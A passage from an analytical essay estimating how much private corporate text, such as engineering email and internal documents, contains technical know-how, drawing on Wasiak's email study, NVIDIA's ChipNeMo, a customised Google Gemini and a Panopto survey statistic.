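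If a tenth of the 75 billion tokens in the Spirit sale are usable, getting 5T usable tokens would require about 700 archives of the same size, at a cost of $7 billion. Paying people to write that much would probably cost more. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day could write 70T words a year for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. At that rate, 5T tokens would cost more than $10 billion.

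Obtaining 10% of the usable text would take about 7,000 such archives and cost about $70 billion, which is more than even the brokers claim developers are spending. Few companies of Spirit's size go bankrupt in a year, so most of the text would have to come from companies still in business, which have more to lose from exposing it.

If training sets keep growing 2.4-fold a year, adding all 530T to the 100T of usable web text would delay a shortage by about two years. Adding 5T would delay it by about three weeks.

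## What fraction carries technical know-how?

There is no worldwide estimate of how much private text is technical know-how. Villalobos and colleagues, Educating Silicon, IDC and Hilbert estimated amounts of text or data, but not this share. The only evidence is indirect: one close study of engineers' email, and counts from a few companies that measured their own technical text before training a language model on it. I filled the gaps with my own guesses, and the results suggest that about 0.4% of original private text is technical. The true share could easily be ten times lower or a few times higher.

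### What each percentage would amount to

The published technical record is a useful yardstick. Educating Silicon estimates that it contains about 1T tokens of academic articles and 0.2T tokens of patents. For articles, the blog started from a 2014 estimate of 114 million English-language papers on the web, raised it to about 140 million to cover other languages, then added the 4 to 5 million articles that researchers publish each year. Modern patent applications average about 12,000 words, which would give 0.33T tokens for all 21 million patent documents. Its 0.2T estimate is lower because older patents are shorter and some applications overlap with grants.

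Academic articles also include history and literary criticism, so 1T somewhat overstates the technical part.

If there were 1,000T tokens of private text and 1% of them were technical, that would be 10T, or ten times the total in all academic articles. At 0.01%, it would be 0.1T, or a tenth of that total. The last column of the table uses 3,500T, the middle estimate of private text after removing copies and automatic messages.

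| Technical share | Out of 1,000T | Compared with academic articles | Out of 3,500T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10T | 10 times | 35T |
| 0.1% | 1T | equal | 3.5T |
| 0.01% | 0.1T | a tenth | 0.35T |

The public web has a much higher technical share than any of these. About 9% of the English web text that Reflection AI collected is technical, which comes to 10T tokens. 1,000T tokens of private text would contain as much if only 1% were technical.

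But the 9% depends on a broad definition, and developers who want industrial text keep far less. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, used one classifier to find web pages in six industrial categories and another to score them for teaching value and information density. About 25 billion tokens (0.025T) passed. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes a similar filter that selects manufacturing text from FineWeb. A stricter definition would also shrink the private share, so the public and private shares need to be compared under the same definition.

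### The email of one engineering project

*A Content Based Approach for Investigating the Role and Use of Email* (Wasiak, 2010), a University of Bath doctoral thesis, examines 16,000 emails from the first four years of a large engineering project. Software, systems and mechanical engineers at two sites worked on the project, designing and building a complex system for an industrial customer.

Two researchers read 800 of the emails, roughly every twentieth one, and labelled each by topic and purpose. To test the labels, both researchers labelled the same 60 emails. Their agreement on whether an email concerned the product was 0.87, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

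The study found that 23% of the emails were solely about the product and its design, 55% were solely about running the project, and 11% were about both. So about a third of the emails discussed the product. A quarter of all emails dealt with administration, such as arranging meetings and booking rooms. Product features came up in 16%, materials and performance in 3 or 4% each, and how to manufacture the product in only 1%.

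An email can mention a product without explaining how to design it. "The pump arrives on Tuesday" is about delivery, and "the customer prefers the larger pump" contains little know-how. Wasiak's labels for each email's purpose allow a stricter count. Among emails about the product, the project or both, about 15% concerned the product and helped to solve a problem, for example by exploring an option or proposing a fix.

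Both shares could be too high for the project's email as a whole. Staff chose which messages to copy into the central archive, and they presumably left out many trivial ones. An email also counted as product-related even if only part of it discussed the product. But Wasiak counted emails rather than words, so the technical share of the text would be higher if technical emails were longer than the rest.

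The share also varied widely between people and over time. Some engineers at outside companies wrote almost entirely about the product, while commercial managers rarely did. Product emails rose sharply during testing. A sample from one mailbox or one month could therefore lead to a very different estimate.

The technical share of an engineering project's email should be near the top of the range for work email. By contrast, code and IT tickets make up only about 0.5% of the estimated text in Spirit Airlines' archive, based on the inventory attached to the sale agreement. The airline's emails and files presumably contain more technical material, such as maintenance instructions, but nobody has published a breakdown.

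### A rough worldwide estimate

The email study can be combined with the earlier estimate of office writing:

technical text = original office text × share written in technical jobs × technical share of that writing

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original office text | 80T | 500T | 1,800T | Estimate from the number of office workers |
| Share written in technical jobs | 5% | 10% | 20% | Assumption |
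| Technical share of that writing | 15% | 25% | 35% | Wasiak's stricter and looser counts |
| **Technical text** | **0.6T** | **12.5T** | **126T** | |

The middle result of 12.5T is about 0.4% of the 3,500T of original private text. It is about twelve times the amount of text in all academic articles, and close to the 10T of technical text in Reflection AI's web collection.

Combining the ranges as for email and office text gives about 1.5T to 50T, or 0.04% to 1.4% of original private text. Even this range depends on a guess about technical jobs and on one project whose emails are now about twenty years old. It also assumes that the share measured in emails holds for reports, manuals and chat, though manuals are surely more technical than email and chat is probably less so.

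The estimate leaves out private code, which could add 3T to 20T, and technical writing in personal messages. Most people rarely explain technical things in messages, but if only 0.1% of the other 3,000T were technical, it would add 3T.

### Companies that counted their technical text

A few companies have published the size of the internal collections they used to train models. The most detailed breakdown comes from Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023), in *ChipNeMo*, who trained models to help engineers at the chip company NVIDIA. They gathered 23.1 billion tokens of internal text on chip design:

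| Contents | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Source files for chip designs | 11.9 billion |
| Documentation | 4.5 billion |
| Summaries of bugs | 2.4 billion |
| Verification (checks that a design works) | 2.3 billion |
| Other | 2.0 billion |

Half of the collection is design source, which is closer to program code than to prose. Documentation and bug summaries total 6.9 billion tokens. Under the middle assumptions for office writing, each worker produces about 0.7 million tokens of stored original text, so nearly 10,000 workers would produce that much. At a company with 25,000 employees, it would be almost 40% of all office text. Technical companies may have a much higher technical share than the worldwide average. However, some of these documents could be near-copies, since Liu and colleagues describe removing only exact duplicates.

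Google's collection is far larger. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes training a version of Gemini on about a trillion tokens of Google's internal engineering data, which is as much text as all academic articles contain.

But in an illustrative breakdown, Kini and colleagues class only 5% of it, or about 50 billion tokens, as "knowledge", meaning technical documentation, design documents, and questions and answers between staff. Code makes up 25%, and most of the rest records how engineers work, such as which files they opened, what a reviewer objected to, and which edit fixed a failed build.

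The trillion tokens probably also include a lot of repetition. Google's main code archive has billions of lines, but 5 billion lines at ten tokens each would be only 50 billion tokens. The training data reaches a trillion partly because the same code appears in several formats and again in the records of each change.

Other companies draw more on public or purchased material. About 25 billion of the 40 billion industrial tokens in *IndustryLLM* came from the open web, 10 billion from a trading platform's transactions, catalogues and buyers' questions, and 5 billion from technical standards and reference works. About half of the total is synthetic or rewritten. The developers added the standards because web pages contain too little on exact engineering tolerances.

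*Wnuan* (2026) describes a model that learned a company's policies, technical standards and operating procedures from questions and answers made from the company's documents. *Software Engineering LLMs* (2026) describes a large technology firm whose own coding model serves more than 100,000 internal developers.

None of these collections gives the technical fraction of a company's text, because the developers set out to collect technical material and didn't count everything else.

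### How much the training helped

Training a model on internal text would make little difference if that text only repeated what the model had already learned from the web. Liu and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions, comparing Meta's Llama 2 before and after training on NVIDIA's text. They also tested GPT-4, a stronger model without that training.

| Questions about | Llama 2 70B | ChipNeMo 70B | GPT-4 |
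|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's own designs | 52.3% | 76.6% | 58.4% |
| Scripts for chip-design tools | 64.9% | 73.9% | 77.4% |
| Bugs | 56.9% | 65.8% | 63.4% |
| Circuit design in general | 67.0% | 71.7% | 79.0% |

The score on NVIDIA's own designs rose by 24 points, but the score on general circuit design rose by less than five, so the internal text was most useful for facts about NVIDIA. GPT-4 did better than the trained model on general circuit design without seeing NVIDIA's documents.

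The Google model had a more realistic test. In September 2025, Kini and colleagues ran a blind trial over seven working days with 29,000 developers, some using the customised model and others ordinary Gemini. The customised model needed 23% fewer rounds of conversation to do what a developer wanted. The share of its accepted code that survived into the final version was about 17% higher. On two internal benchmarks, its scores were only 4 to 5% higher.

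Some of this gain came from knowledge that has no use outside Google. For example, ordinary Gemini needed many more attempts to get the company's internal build rules right. Those rules are technical know-how, but they would be little use to a developer training a model for the public.

The two projects can't show how the benefit grows with the amount of text, because Google used about 40 times as many tokens as NVIDIA but also started from a much better model and used different tests. Kini and colleagues also didn't compare their model directly with one that looks up internal documents as needed. Looking up documents might have provided part of the benefit without any training.

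### Why token counts mislead

A small amount of text can be very useful. Suppose a factory has a one-page recipe for a coating that other manufacturers can't reproduce. The recipe, at about 600 tokens, could be more useful to an engineer than a million chat messages, which have about 7.5 million tokens.

Liu and colleagues gave models access to about 1,800 internal documents and asked 88 questions that NVIDIA's designers had written from them. They split the documents into 67,000 passages of about 512 characters, totalling roughly 9 million tokens, or 0.04% of the size of the training collection. Looking up passages raised GPT-4's average rating by 1.68 points on a seven-point scale. The test favoured these documents, since the questions came from them, but it shows that a small amount of relevant text can be enough to improve a model's answers.

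Wasiak also reports that only 2% of the project's emails, or about 320 in the whole archive, mentioned a possible future problem, but that failing to pass on even one of them could have ruined the project.

A large amount of technical text can also contain little that is new. Companies write their own introductions to programming languages, safety rules and statistical methods, and much of this material repeats textbooks. NVIDIA's 23.1 billion tokens roughly equal a year of the world's journal articles, assuming 4 to 5 million articles of 4,500 words each, but that does not mean the company's files contain as much new knowledge.

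More technical text can make a model worse. Kini and colleagues added examples of step-by-step reasoning to their training data, expecting them to help, but the examples interfered with the model's ability to use software tools. In an early version, training on internal data cut the competitive programming score from 16.6% to 1.3%. Mixing in some of Gemini's original training data and adding the internal data at an earlier stage raised the score to 12%.

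### Does 42% of company knowledge exist only in people's heads?

Some know-how never becomes text, and according to a popular statistic, this share is 42%. The number comes from Panopto's *Inefficient Knowledge Sharing Costs Large Businesses $47 Million Per Year* (2018), which reported an online survey of 1,001 American employees. Panopto, which sells software for recording and searching training videos, ran the survey with the polling company YouGov.

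Panopto reported that 42% of the knowledge employees needed for their jobs was unique to them, so their colleagues couldn't do that part of the work. The claim was about knowledge that colleagues didn't share, which may still be written down. For example, an engineer can be the only person who understands a machine and still have a folder full of notes about it. Later versions of the claim instead described this as knowledge that no document contains.

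Panopto defines unique knowledge as everything an employee gains through specialised training and insider learning, according to OEB's *Unshared Knowledge Costs Money* (2019), an article about the survey. Specialised training usually comes with written material.

The survey also relied on employees' own estimates of what percentage of their knowledge their colleagues lack, which seems hard to judge accurately. According to Panopto's *How Much Time Is Lost To Knowledge Sharing Inefficiencies At Work?*, a third of the respondents worked in learning and development, and this group may have been more concerned about lost knowledge than most employees. Respondents also reported spending about 5 hours a week waiting for colleagues' knowledge, 8 hours searching for information and 6 hours duplicating other people's work. Unless these overlap, they total almost half of a 40-hour week.

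Older statistics are no better supported. *The Information Challenge* (2005), a Joining Dots blog post, attributes a 2002 finding to the research firm Gartner that employees get 50 to 75% of their relevant information directly from other people. In *Have I Perpetuated an ECM Urban Legend?*, Mancini (2010) lists a claim he had often seen in presentations and had come to doubt, that 90% of corporate memory exists on paper. The claim supposedly came from the same untraceable Coopers & Lybrand report as the 80% figure for unstructured data. If 90% of a company's knowledge were on paper, at most 10% could exist only in people's heads, not 42%.

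Research on engineers supports the idea that people are an important source of technical know-how, but it doesn't establish a fixed percentage. Thomas Allen found in 1977 that engineers were about five times more likely to turn to a colleague than to a document. Later studies also found that engineers preferred to ask colleagues, mainly because colleagues were easy to reach. *An exploration into the information seeking behaviours of engineers* reports a small British survey of 58 engineers and 57 scientists, whose most-used sources were colleagues and documents within their own organisations.

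When an engineer gets information by asking a colleague, it may already be written down. Engineers often ask someone which document to read, or look through documents to find out whom to ask. A colleague might also answer a question by sending a file, such as the current drawing.

Some technical know-how stays out of the files. Wasiak found that emails supported design work and often backed up decisions people had made elsewhere, but that little of the designing took place in the emails. If people made those decisions in a meeting or on the phone and nobody took notes, the archive may record what they chose but not why.
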